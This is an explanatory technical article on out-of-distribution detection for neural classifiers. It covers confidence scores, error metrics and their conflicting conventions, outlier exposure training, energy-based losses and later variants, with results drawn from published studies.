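# Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Exposure and Expert Feedback

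## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how its errors are counted

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input is unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which assign every input to one of K fixed classes, even when none of them is right. The detector separately decides whether to accept the classifier's answer or withhold it and pass the input to a person.

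*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) gives a more serious example, in which a model that classifies brain scans as either healthy or showing Alzheimer's disease receives a scan from a patient with some other illness. Both of the model's possible answers are then wrong. The field's name goes back to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

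### Why a classifier can be confident about something it has never seen

A detector would be almost superfluous if a classifier's confidence dropped whenever the input belonged to none of its classes. To see why it often does not, it helps to look at how the confidence arises. The network first computes one real number per class, the logit, written $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

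$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

These probabilities add up to one, with no entry for "none of the above". They also depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a familiar picture the logits 10, 2 and 1, and a strange picture the logits 5, −3 and −4. The evidence for the first class is much weaker in the strange picture, but the gaps are the same, so the softmax probability of the first class is 99.95% both times. The exponential function also turns a modest lead into near certainty. With two classes, a lead of 5 gives the leading class a probability of 99.3%.

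When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average probability for the top class was 91%. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that this overconfidence gets worse with distance in ReLU networks, a very common family that uses the function max(0, t) between layers. These networks divide the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays within a single region, where the logits grow in proportion to the multiplier and at different rates for different classes. The gap between the largest logit and the others therefore grows without limit, and the top probability tends to 1.

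The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes share the same linear part in the region. Hein and colleagues point out that it does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded and so an image cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data. The theorem therefore explains a tendency of these networks but does not predict their confidence on a particular unusual photograph.

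Softmax confidence is still useful for detection, which depends only on how inputs rank by confidence. In the experiment with noise, a randomly chosen, correctly classified digit got a higher top probability than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. The 91% confidence on noise is misleading as a probability of being right, but it is lower than what real digits usually get.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

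An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution the model was trained on, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. In classification, this means an input is ID if it belongs to one of the training classes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) noted that earlier work lacked a formal definition and supplied one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, an expanded version of a widely used benchmark. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if almost all of its probability lies in regions where the training distribution has almost none. Their example is a photograph of a car given to an animal classifier.

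Inputs in deployment can differ from the training data through semantic shift, which brings new classes, or covariate shift, which changes how known classes look. Usually only semantic shift counts as OOD. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a bicycle appearing in front of a system that has no bicycle category. Covariate shift occurs when the same system has to work at night. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images $P(x)$ while the relation of label to image $P(y \mid x)$ stays fixed, and semantic shift as the case where the training and test data share no labels.

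Mainstream work aims to flag only semantic shift. A good classifier should still recognise a dog in a blurry photograph, but even a robust classifier can't correctly label an object whose class is missing from its list. Yang and colleagues mention exceptions such as medical imaging and other high-risk uses, where the operator may want the model to refuse any input that departs from its training data, including blurred images. Whether an input is OOD therefore depends partly on what the operator wants the model to handle, so an expert who labels inputs needs to know which rule applies.

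Outliers also differ in how hard they are to spot. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes, while far-OOD inputs plainly differ from them. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, a photograph of an apple is near-OOD and a handwritten digit is far-OOD. In the first edition of the *OpenOOD* benchmark (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), near-OOD sets have only semantic shift, while far-OOD sets also have an obvious covariate shift.

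That rule is hard to apply to ImageNet, which has a thousand very diverse classes. Zhang and colleagues instead grouped its outlier sets by how well existing detectors performed on them, so "near" means little more than "hard for current detectors" for ImageNet. As a result, the iNaturalist dataset of nature photographs became far-OOD in 2023, although the 2022 edition had not listed it as such.

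### Scores and thresholds

Nearly every detector has the same two parts. A score $S(x)$ is a number computed for each input, higher when the input is more likely to be ID. A threshold $\tau$ turns the number into a decision: the detector accepts the input as ID if $S(x) \ge \tau$ and flags it as OOD if $S(x) < \tau$. (Some papers, *OpenOOD v1.5* among them, let the score run the other way. Changing its sign removes the difference.)

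The oldest score for neural classifiers, and still the usual baseline, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of Hendrycks and Gimpel. It is simply the classifier's probability for its top class:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \, p_k(x)$$

The energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses the logits before the softmax. The energy of an input is $E(x) = -T \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)/T}$, where $T$ is a temperature parameter. Familiar inputs should have low energy, so the score is the energy with its sign reversed. With $T = 1$:

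$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -E(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

This is a smooth version of the largest logit. For the two pictures above it is about 10 and 5, although their MSP is identical. The two scores are related by $\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k f_k(x) - S_{\text{energy}}(x)$. Both terms on the right tend to be larger for ID inputs, so subtracting them cancels much of the difference that a detector could use. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number from the SVHN dataset have softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, also gives as its reason for trying energy that softmax normalises away the absolute size of the logits.

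Liu and colleagues argue that familiar inputs have large logits because ordinary training pushes up the logit of the correct class, which dominates the sum and so lowers the energy of the training data. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy without changing the training loss. The better support is experimental. With the same CIFAR-10 classifier and thresholds that accepted 95% of ID images, the detector let through an average of 51% of outliers across six outlier datasets when it used MSP, and 33% when it used energy.

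Other scores measure distance. The KNN score, from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022), is the negative of the distance between the network's internal representation of the input and that of the k-th nearest training example.

### Error rates

A detector can make two mistakes: it can accept an OOD input, or it can flag an ID input. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of ID inputs that it accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts:

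$$\text{TPR}(\tau) = P(S(x) \ge \tau \mid x \text{ is ID}), \qquad \text{FPR}(\tau) = P(S(x) \ge \tau \mid x \text{ is OOD})$$

The false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags, so it equals one minus the TPR. Raising the threshold lowers the FPR and raises the false-alarm rate.

To compare detectors with a single number, researchers commonly report FPR95, the FPR at the threshold where the TPR is 95%. They can find that threshold using only ID data, which is plentiful, by scoring held-out ID inputs and placing the threshold so that 95% of the scores lie above it. However, this procedure doesn't limit the FPR. Vishwakarma and colleagues cite FPRs between 60% and 96% from the OpenOOD benchmark.

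AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves, and it equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 50%. FPR95 and AUROC can rank detectors differently because FPR95 measures one point on the curve, while AUROC averages over all of it, including impractical thresholds. When Liu and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 classifier on images of textures, energy had a better FPR95 than MSP (52.8% against 59.3%) but a worse AUROC (85.2% against 88.5%).

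The last common measure, AUPR, is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Precision is the share of true positives among the inputs that the detector labels positive, and recall is the share of all positives that it finds. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on which class counts as positive and how common that class is. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on six subjects of Reuters news stories and used two other subjects as outliers. The AUROC was 92%. With ID stories as the positive class, the AUPR was 100%, compared with 95% for random guessing. With outliers as the positive class, it was 56%, compared with 4.5% for guessing. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (2023) calls these AUPR-IN and AUPR-OUT, but many tables print only "AUPR".

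### Two opposite errors with one name

A more serious problem is that the meaning of "false positive" depends on which class is called positive. In medicine, a positive test means the doctor has found something, so by analogy outliers should be the positive class. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) uses this convention. Its method, outlier exposure, trains a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a large auxiliary set of outliers. The paper reports the method's success as FPR95, which in this paper is the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of outliers.

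Most later papers treat ID as the positive class, so a false positive is an outlier mistaken for ID. These include papers by Liu and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Vishwakarma and colleagues, and, more recently, *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). But the convention is not settled. OpenOOD treated ID as positive in its 2022 edition and OOD as positive in its 2023 edition. In software, the metric code of pytorch-ood maps OOD inputs to the positive class, while the detectors library labels ID inputs positive when it computes the FPR at 95% TPR. Even everyday terms are used inconsistently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, defines FPR95 as the share of OOD samples taken for ID, but then describes it as a measure of "false alarms".

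The two numbers can be far apart. Suppose ID scores are normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. To accept 95% of ID inputs, the threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations below the ID mean, at 3 − 1.645 = 1.355. An OOD score exceeds this threshold if it is more than 1.355/2 ≈ 0.68 standard deviations above the OOD mean, so the detector wrongly accepts about 25% of OOD inputs. To catch 95% of OOD inputs instead, the threshold must rise to 0 + 1.645 × 2 = 3.29, and the detector then wrongly rejects about 61% of ID inputs.

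| Threshold | ID accepted | ID flagged | OOD accepted | OOD caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.355 | 95% | 5% | 25% | 75% |
| 3.29 | 39% | 61% | 5% | 95% |

The same detector has an FPR95 of 25% or 61%, depending on which paper's convention is used. Its AUROC is 91% under both, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score doesn't change how often a positive example outranks a negative one. The two FPR95 values describe different points on the ROC curve, so no formula can convert one into the other without the curve itself.

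Published results show the same thing. Hendrycks and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both applied MSP to a wide residual network (a type of image classifier) for CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as outliers. Their AUROCs are 91.8% and 91.9%, so the two detectors rank the images about equally well, but their FPR95s are 28.8% and 48.5%. With textures as outliers, the AUROCs are 88.4% and 88.5%, and the FPR95s are 42.8% and 59.3%. The papers almost certainly measured opposite errors of nearly identical detectors, so putting their FPR95s in one table would make the baseline appear to have become much worse in two years. From here on, FPR means the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID unless stated otherwise.

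Which error matters more depends on the use. Vishwakarma and colleagues argue that accepting an outlier is worse in safety-critical work, because the patient with the unknown disease then gets a diagnosis that no doctor has checked, while a false alarm only takes up a doctor's time. But reviewing many false alarms can take a lot of time. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the scores are those of the worked example. At the lower threshold, the detector misses 25 outliers and flags about 570 inputs for review. At the higher threshold, it misses 5 outliers and flags nearly 6,200 inputs.

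The calculation also assumes that the outliers stay the same. If a new kind that is harder to detect raises their mean score from 0 to 1, the lower threshold lets through 43% of them instead of 25%. The false-alarm rate remains at 5%, so an operator who watches only ID data would not notice the change.

### Where an expert can help

Information about real outliers has to come from outside, and it can enter a detector through the training data, the score or the threshold.

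The network learns what unfamiliar inputs look like by training on outliers. Auxiliary outliers are collected in advance and may have little in common with those the model encounters in deployment. Yang and colleagues note that the benefit depends heavily on how closely the two match. An expert can label inputs from deployment so that developers can retrain the model on outliers that actually occurred. The expert can also identify known classes in unfamiliar forms, such as the blurry dog, which belong among the ID examples.

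Another option is to correct the network's scores without changing the network. For instance, expert labels may show that one kind of outlier regularly scores higher than most ID inputs. Raising the threshold would not help much, because any threshold high enough to reject those outliers would also reject most ID inputs. A correction fitted to the labels can lower the scores of that kind of input and leave other scores roughly unchanged.

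Expert labels help set the threshold by providing an estimate of the FPR, which ID data cannot provide. With a fair sample of inputs that an expert has identified as OOD, one can calculate the share that scores above each candidate threshold and pick the lowest threshold that keeps this share under the chosen limit, with some allowance for sampling error. If experts see only the inputs that the detector flags, the sample will miss the outliers that it accepts, which are the errors that the FPR measures. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore also send the expert a small random share of the accepted inputs.

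## Training a classifier to be unsure about outliers

Ordinary training shows a classifier only inputs that belong to one of its classes, so nothing discourages a confident answer when none of the classes is right. Outlier exposure adds auxiliary outliers and penalises confident answers on them, which trains the network to spread the probability evenly over the classes for outliers while still classifying ID examples correctly. The detector can still flag inputs with a low MSP. Ideally, the MSP will also fall for kinds of outliers that the auxiliary set doesn't contain.

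### The loss function

Hendrycks and colleagues stated the method in a general form that also covers models other than classifiers. If $L$ is the model's original loss and $L_{\text{OE}}$ is a loss on outliers, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\Big[L(x,y) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{aux}}}\big[L_{\text{OE}}(x',x,y)\big]\Big]$$

where $D_{\text{in}}$ is the ID data, $D_{\text{aux}}$ is the set of auxiliary outliers, and $\lambda$ sets how much the outliers count. The choice of $L_{\text{OE}}$ depends on the model and the score. For a classifier that uses MSP, the objective becomes

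$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{aux}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on labelled ID data. The second is the cross-entropy of the network's prediction relative to the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. Kimin Lee and colleagues had already used this penalty on artificial outliers from a generative network. The 2018 paper applied it to large, varied collections of real images and text. It set λ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, and classification accuracy hardly changed at these values.

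Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an outlier the probabilities (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). The outlier loss is −(ln 0.9 + 2 ln 0.05)/3 ≈ 2.03, and nearly all of it comes from the two classes with too little probability. The loss is lowest, at ln 3 ≈ 1.10, when all three probabilities are equal. Its derivative with respect to the k-th logit is $p_k - 1/K$, which here gives (0.57, −0.28, −0.28). Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it lowers the first logit and raises the other two. If a step of size 1 acted directly on the logits, the first class's lead would shrink from 2.89 to 2.04 and its probability from 90% to 79%.

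The step changes the network's weights, which also changes its predictions for many other inputs. This is why training on one set of outliers can help with another, and why too large a λ can damage the classifier.

### The prediction that minimises the loss

A network flexible enough to choose its prediction separately for every input would have a simple best answer. Write $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ for the probability densities of the ID data and the auxiliary outliers at $x$, and $P(y \mid x)$ for the true probability of label $y$ when $x$ is ID. The input $x$ then contributes the following to the expected loss:

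$$-\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\sum_y P(y\mid x)\log p_y(x)\;-\;\lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)\sum_y \frac{1}{K}\log p_y(x)$$

Dividing by the total weight $p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda p_{\text{out}}(x)$ doesn't move the minimum, and it leaves

$$-\sum_y \Big[r(x)\,P(y\mid x) + \frac{1-r(x)}{K}\Big]\log p_y(x), \qquad r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

The terms in square brackets add up to one over the classes, so this is again a cross-entropy between two distributions. A cross-entropy is smallest when the two distributions are equal, and the best prediction is therefore

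$$p^*_y(x) = r(x)\,P(y\mid x) + \frac{1-r(x)}{K}$$

$r(x)$ is the probability that an input $x$ is ID when ID inputs and auxiliary outliers arrive in the ratio 1 to λ. The ideal network outputs a weighted average of the correct class probabilities, with weight $r(x)$, and the uniform distribution, with weight $1 - r(x)$. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) proves this result with a longer argument.

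With ten classes, λ = 0.5 and an input whose label would be certain if it were ID, r is 2/3 and the MSP is 0.70 where the ID and outlier densities are equal. Where outliers are ten times denser, r is 1/6 and the MSP is 0.25. Where there are only outliers, the MSP falls to its minimum of 0.10. A different λ would change these values but not their order, because the MSP for inputs with a clear label rises with the ratio of ID density to outlier density.

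But many ID inputs don't have a clear label. An image that is equally likely to show a cat or a dog has an ideal MSP of 0.5 even if no outlier resembles it. An image with a clear label has the same ideal MSP where outliers are 2.5 times as dense as ID data. A detector that uses this score to reject the second image will therefore also reject the first, which is a false alarm.

Bitterwolf and colleagues give an extreme case in which a classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin from a photograph of one side. The national side identifies the country, but the common side is the same for every country, so the right prediction for it is uniform. If the auxiliary outliers are poker chips, the right prediction for them is uniform too. The coin's common side and a poker chip then get identical scores, although a person could easily tell them apart.

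The problem lies in the score, because a network could easily learn that a poker chip isn't a coin. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that several methods which train on outliers estimate the same two quantities, the probability $r(x)$ of being ID and the class probabilities $P(y \mid x)$, and differ in how they combine them. One score is $r(x)$ alone. Another is the product $r(x)\max_y P(y\mid x)$. Outlier exposure with MSP uses $r(x)\,[\max_y P(y\mid x) - 1/K] + 1/K$. For ten issuing countries and an ideal network, the scores are:

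| Photograph | r alone | Product | Outlier exposure with MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| National side of a coin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common side of a coin | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Poker chip | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

If the test outliers come from the same distribution as the auxiliary ones, r alone is the best possible score. Otherwise, the classifier's uncertainty can add information that r lacks, and a score that combines the two may do better.

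The formula also doesn't apply where both densities are zero, because r is undefined there. Inputs in these regions contribute nothing to the loss, so every prediction for them is equally good by that measure. Whether the network has low confidence there depends on how it generalises from its training examples. This matters because new kinds of outlier may well fall in these regions.

Adding random noise to the auxiliary set would formally give every possible image a nonzero density, but it hardly helps. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from uniform noise. The network did this perfectly, but its average AUROC on seven other kinds of outlier was 46%, slightly worse than chance. Random noise almost never resembles a real photograph, so training on it does not constrain the network's predictions for other photographs.

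Even real photographs work poorly as training outliers for some test images. In the same paper, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with OpenImages photographs as outliers had an FPR95 of 3.5% on other OpenImages photographs, 9.6% on house numbers, and 54% on CIFAR-100, whose small photographs show objects from other classes. An ordinary classifier had an FPR95 of 60% on CIFAR-100, so training with outliers helped only a little on these near-OOD images.

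### The experiments of 2018

Hendrycks and colleagues first trained ordinary classifiers and then fine-tuned copies with the outlier loss. In most of the image experiments, they fine-tuned wide residual networks for ten epochs (passes through the ID data). The text classifiers were small recurrent networks, fine-tuned for two epochs. The auxiliary outliers were web images from 80 Million Tiny Images for the smallest pictures, images from ImageNet-22K for larger ones, and sentences from Wikipedia for text. They removed overlapping images so that the auxiliary and test outliers would be disjoint.

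Earlier work often tuned settings separately for each kind of test outlier, which a developer can't do when the outliers are unknown. The 2018 paper instead chose λ with artificial validation outliers, such as noise and images with shuffled patches or inverted colours. It then tested each classifier on eight to ten other kinds of outlier.

The table gives averages over those kinds. By the paper's convention, each error rate is the false-alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of outliers (90% for the two text datasets).

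| ID data | False alarms, MSP | False alarms, with outlier exposure | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, with outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 object classes) | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |
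| 20 Newsgroups (forum posts) | 42.4% | 4.9% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| TREC (questions) | 43.5% | 0.8% | 82.1% | 99.3% |

Some of the gains carried over to outliers very different from those used in training. The house-number classifier was trained with only natural photographs as outliers, but its false-alarm rate against icons and emojis fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. The false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 also fell for a network with a different architecture, from 28.4% to 14.0%.

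The averages hide some failures. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the false-alarm rate only fell from 64.9% to 62.1%. When the Places365 classifier was tested on 69 scene categories that were not in its training data, the rate rose slightly, from 87.3% to 87.5%. The same classifier's false-alarm rate against artificial blobs fell from 73.7% to 0.1%, which helped lower the average. Both failures probably happened because the test outliers looked more like the ID classes than like the auxiliary outliers. An unfamiliar kind of street or room looks more like the scenes in Places365 than like most of ImageNet's objects.

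This training can lower the false-alarm rate even for near-OOD inputs. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the rate fell from 43.5% to 28.0%. Some far-OOD inputs remained hard to detect. With Tiny ImageNet as the ID data and images in which every value was randomly −1 or 1 as the outliers, the rate fell only from 51.7% to 49.0%.

Part of the remaining error came from the score. Training with a uniform target affects all the class probabilities, but MSP uses only the largest. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution as the score. With this score, the outlier in the worked example would get 2.03 before training and 1.10 after ideal training. The change reduced the average false-alarm rate from 38.5% to 33.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 14.0% to 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet. The gain was especially large for Tiny ImageNet against Gaussian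 noise, where AUROC rose from 76.5% to 97.1%. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the false-alarm rate fell by half a percentage point.

### Fine-tuning or training from scratch

Fine-tuning starts from a network that learned its internal representation without outliers. Training from scratch with outliers lets them shape that representation, and the 2018 paper found that this usually gave better results. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network misclassified 5.16% of ID images. Fine-tuning with outliers raised the error slightly to 5.27%, while training from scratch with them lowered it to 4.26%. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection was 9.5% after fine-tuning and 6.15% after training from scratch.

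Hendrycks and colleagues still used fine-tuning for their main experiments because training from scratch takes more time and sometimes more memory. This is a strong practical reason for a developer who already has a good classifier to fine-tune it.

### Whether the probabilities become trustworthy

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. Researchers usually test calibration only on ID data, but Hendrycks and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs and counted every prediction on an OOD input as wrong. They measured the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy.

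The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had a gap of 19.4% even after temperature tuning, a standard correction that divides all logits by a constant chosen on held-out data. Outlier exposure with the same correction reduced the gap to 9.3%. The gap also fell from 14.7% to 8.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 22.3% to 4.8% on SVHN.

The top probability among K classes can't be lower than 1/K, so the paper also tried rescaling the confidence to $(\text{MSP} - 1/K)/(1 - 1/K)$, which can reach zero. This lowered the CIFAR-10 gap further, to 6.7%. The correction fits the formula for the ideal prediction, because if the label is clear, the rescaled confidence is exactly $r(x)$, the probability that the input is ID.

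But that probability is based on the mix of ID inputs and outliers used in training. If outliers are much rarer in deployment, an ideal network will be less confident than it should be. Better calibration in the experiment therefore doesn't mean an operator can read the MSP as the chance of a correct answer.

### A reject class or a separate output

Another way to use outliers is to give the classifier an extra class for them, called a reject class. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that this detected outliers less well than training towards uniform predictions. Bitterwolf and colleagues later compared the two methods under matched training conditions and found little difference. Across five combinations of ID data and auxiliary outliers, the average FPR95 was 60.8% for ordinary classifiers, 19.5% for outlier exposure and 19.3% to 19.6% for a reject class, depending on the score. These figures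 count outliers accepted as ID, unlike those in the 2018 paper.

The averages don't show the trade-off between scores. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with a reject class, one minus the probability of that class estimates r alone. This score's FPR95 was only 2.4% on house numbers but 72.0% on CIFAR-100, worse than the 60.4% of an ordinary classifier with MSP. Using the largest probability among the ten real classes instead gave 7.5% on house numbers and 55.2% on CIFAR-100. This second score also reflects the classifier's uncertainty, which evidently helps when the outliers resemble ID data more than they resemble the auxiliary set.

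Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained a classifier and a separate ID-or-OOD output on top of a shared network. Combining the two outputs gave an average FPR95 of 18.4%. Sharing the network lowered the FPR95 of the ID-or-OOD output alone on CIFAR-10 to 19.6%, from 23.5% with a completely separate network. When the application is unknown, they recommend the product of r and the largest class probability, with either a reject class or the shared design, as the safest choice. The coin example supports this, since the product still separates a coin's common side from a poker chip.

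A separate output can also estimate the classifier's confidence. Terrance DeVries and Graham Taylor proposed such a confidence branch, trained on ID data only. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned it by adding $0.5\,\mathbb{E}[\log b(x')]$ to the loss, where $b(x')$ is the branch's output between 0 and 1 for an auxiliary outlier. Minimising this term pushes the output towards zero. In the paper's convention, the false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 was 49.3% for MSP, 38.7% for the original branch and 20.8% for the branch with outlier exposure. On Tiny ImageNet, the original branch was slightly worse than MSP (66.9% against 64.3%), but outlier exposure reduced its rate to 20.1%.

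### Models without classes

Some detectors use a density model to estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution, and flag improbable inputs. This can fail badly. Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, an image model, on CIFAR-10, and it assigned higher probabilities to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Its AUROC for detecting the house numbers was 15.8%, far below chance.

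Bitterwolf and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Ranking inputs by a perfect density model is equivalent to ranking them by how easily an ideal classifier would tell them from uniform noise. An image of a house number looks nothing like noise, so there is no reason to expect it to get a low score.

There are no class probabilities to make uniform here, so the outlier loss compares an ID image with an outlier. If $\ell(x)$ is the negative log-likelihood of an image with $N$ pixels, the loss is

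$$\max\{0,\; N + \ell(x_{\text{in}}) - \ell(x_{\text{out}})\}$$

The loss is zero once the outlier's negative log-likelihood per pixel is at least 1 higher than the ID image's. If the ID image has a value of 3.0 per pixel and the outlier 2.5, the loss is 1.5 per pixel, and training raises the outlier's value relative to the ID image's. Two epochs of fine-tuning raised the AUROC on house numbers to 75.8%, and the average over eight kinds of outlier from 65.8% to 83.7%. This is a large improvement, but the average is still well below the 97.8% that the CIFAR-10 classifier reached with outlier exposure.

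For a language model, each prediction is a distribution over the next token (a word or character), so the uniform distribution can again be the target for outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and used Wikipedia text as auxiliary outliers. The test outliers were emails, product reviews, weblogs and other web texts. The average AUROC of a word-level model rose from 81.2% to 99.2%. A character-level model improved from 77.5% to 86.3%, but it still flagged 89% of the ID text when set to catch 90% of outliers.

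### Training the energy instead of the probabilities

Liu and colleagues combined auxiliary outliers with their energy score. They kept the usual classification loss and added 0.1 times the following penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{aux}}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x'))^2\big]$$

The first part penalises ID inputs whose energy is above $m_{\text{in}}$, and the second penalises outliers whose energy is below $m_{\text{out}}$. Both penalties are squared, so large violations count much more than small ones. For CIFAR-10, the best margins were −23 for ID inputs and −5 for outliers. With these margins, an outlier with an energy of −10 has a penalty of 25 before weighting, while one with an energy of −4 has none.

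This penalty has a different optimum from the uniform target. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the class probabilities, so an ideal network can meet the classification and energy goals independently. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that the best energy is $r\,m_{\text{in}} + (1-r)\,m_{\text{out}}$, where $r$ is now the probability that an input is ID when ID data and auxiliary outliers are weighted equally. With the CIFAR-10 margins, the energy score is $5 + 18r$. This depends only on $r$, so an ID input isn't penalised for having an ambiguous class. In the coin example, the common side would score 23 and the poker chip 5.

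Liu and colleagues fine-tuned wide residual networks with each loss, using the same auxiliary images and training schedule. Across six outlier datasets, the FPR95 on CIFAR-10 averaged 8.5% with outlier exposure and 3.3% with the energy penalty, and on CIFAR-100 it averaged 58.1% and 47.6%, respectively. The 8.5% isn't comparable with the 2018 paper's 9.5%, because that figure measures the opposite error on other outliers. Classification accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the original network's.

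Later comparisons didn't reproduce this advantage. Using OpenImages as the auxiliary set, Bitterwolf and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 18.6% for energy and 15.2% for outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, and 35.9% and 35.0% on CIFAR-100. They fine-tuned the energy network with outliers for only ten epochs but used outliers throughout the training of the outlier exposure network, which may explain part of the difference.

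In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned with both losses and still found energy worse, at 18.2% against 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 66.9% against 61.9% on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues had trained each network only once. On this evidence, neither loss is better in general, and the ranking depends on the auxiliary images and training details.

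### The case against uniform targets

A school bus is an outlier for a classifier trained on cats, dogs and trucks, but it looks more like a truck than a cat. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AOE* that a uniform target wrongly erases this relation, a problem they call over-softening. Since the gradient for each logit is $p_k - 1/K$, each small step reduces the difference between any two logits, even when that difference is justified.

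Their method, Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure (AOE), replaces the uniform target with a softened copy of the network's own prediction. It divides the logits by a temperature T, which training adjusts between 1 and 10, then applies the softmax. With T = 2, the prediction (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) gives the target (0.68, 0.16, 0.16). If the target stays fixed during the step, the gradient is (0.22, −0.11, −0.11), less than half as large as with a uniform target. A second loss term pulls the softened prediction towards uniform, which keeps T from settling at 1, where the target would equal the prediction and have no effect.

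The theoretical argument is weaker than the paper suggests. Its main theorem gives an upper bound on the gap between average ID and OOD scores, but lowering that bound doesn't prove that the actual gap is smaller. The bound also includes a remainder of unspecified size. AOE pulls predictions toward uniform more gently, but where there are only outliers, the ideal prediction is still uniform. This is because, for any fixed T above 1, a prediction equals its softened copy only if all the logits are equal.

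A gentler pull towards uniform predictions may still help a real network. The network recognises trucks by the same features that make a school bus look like one, so forcing a uniform prediction for the bus could weaken the evidence for real trucks. Wan and colleagues tested AOE on the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark with a ResNet-18, a common medium-sized image network. The table shows the FPR95 for the version that trains the temperature and the network together.

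| ID data | Near-OOD, outlier exposure | Near-OOD, AOE | Far-OOD, outlier exposure | Far-OOD, AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 17.4% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.7% | 30.1% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
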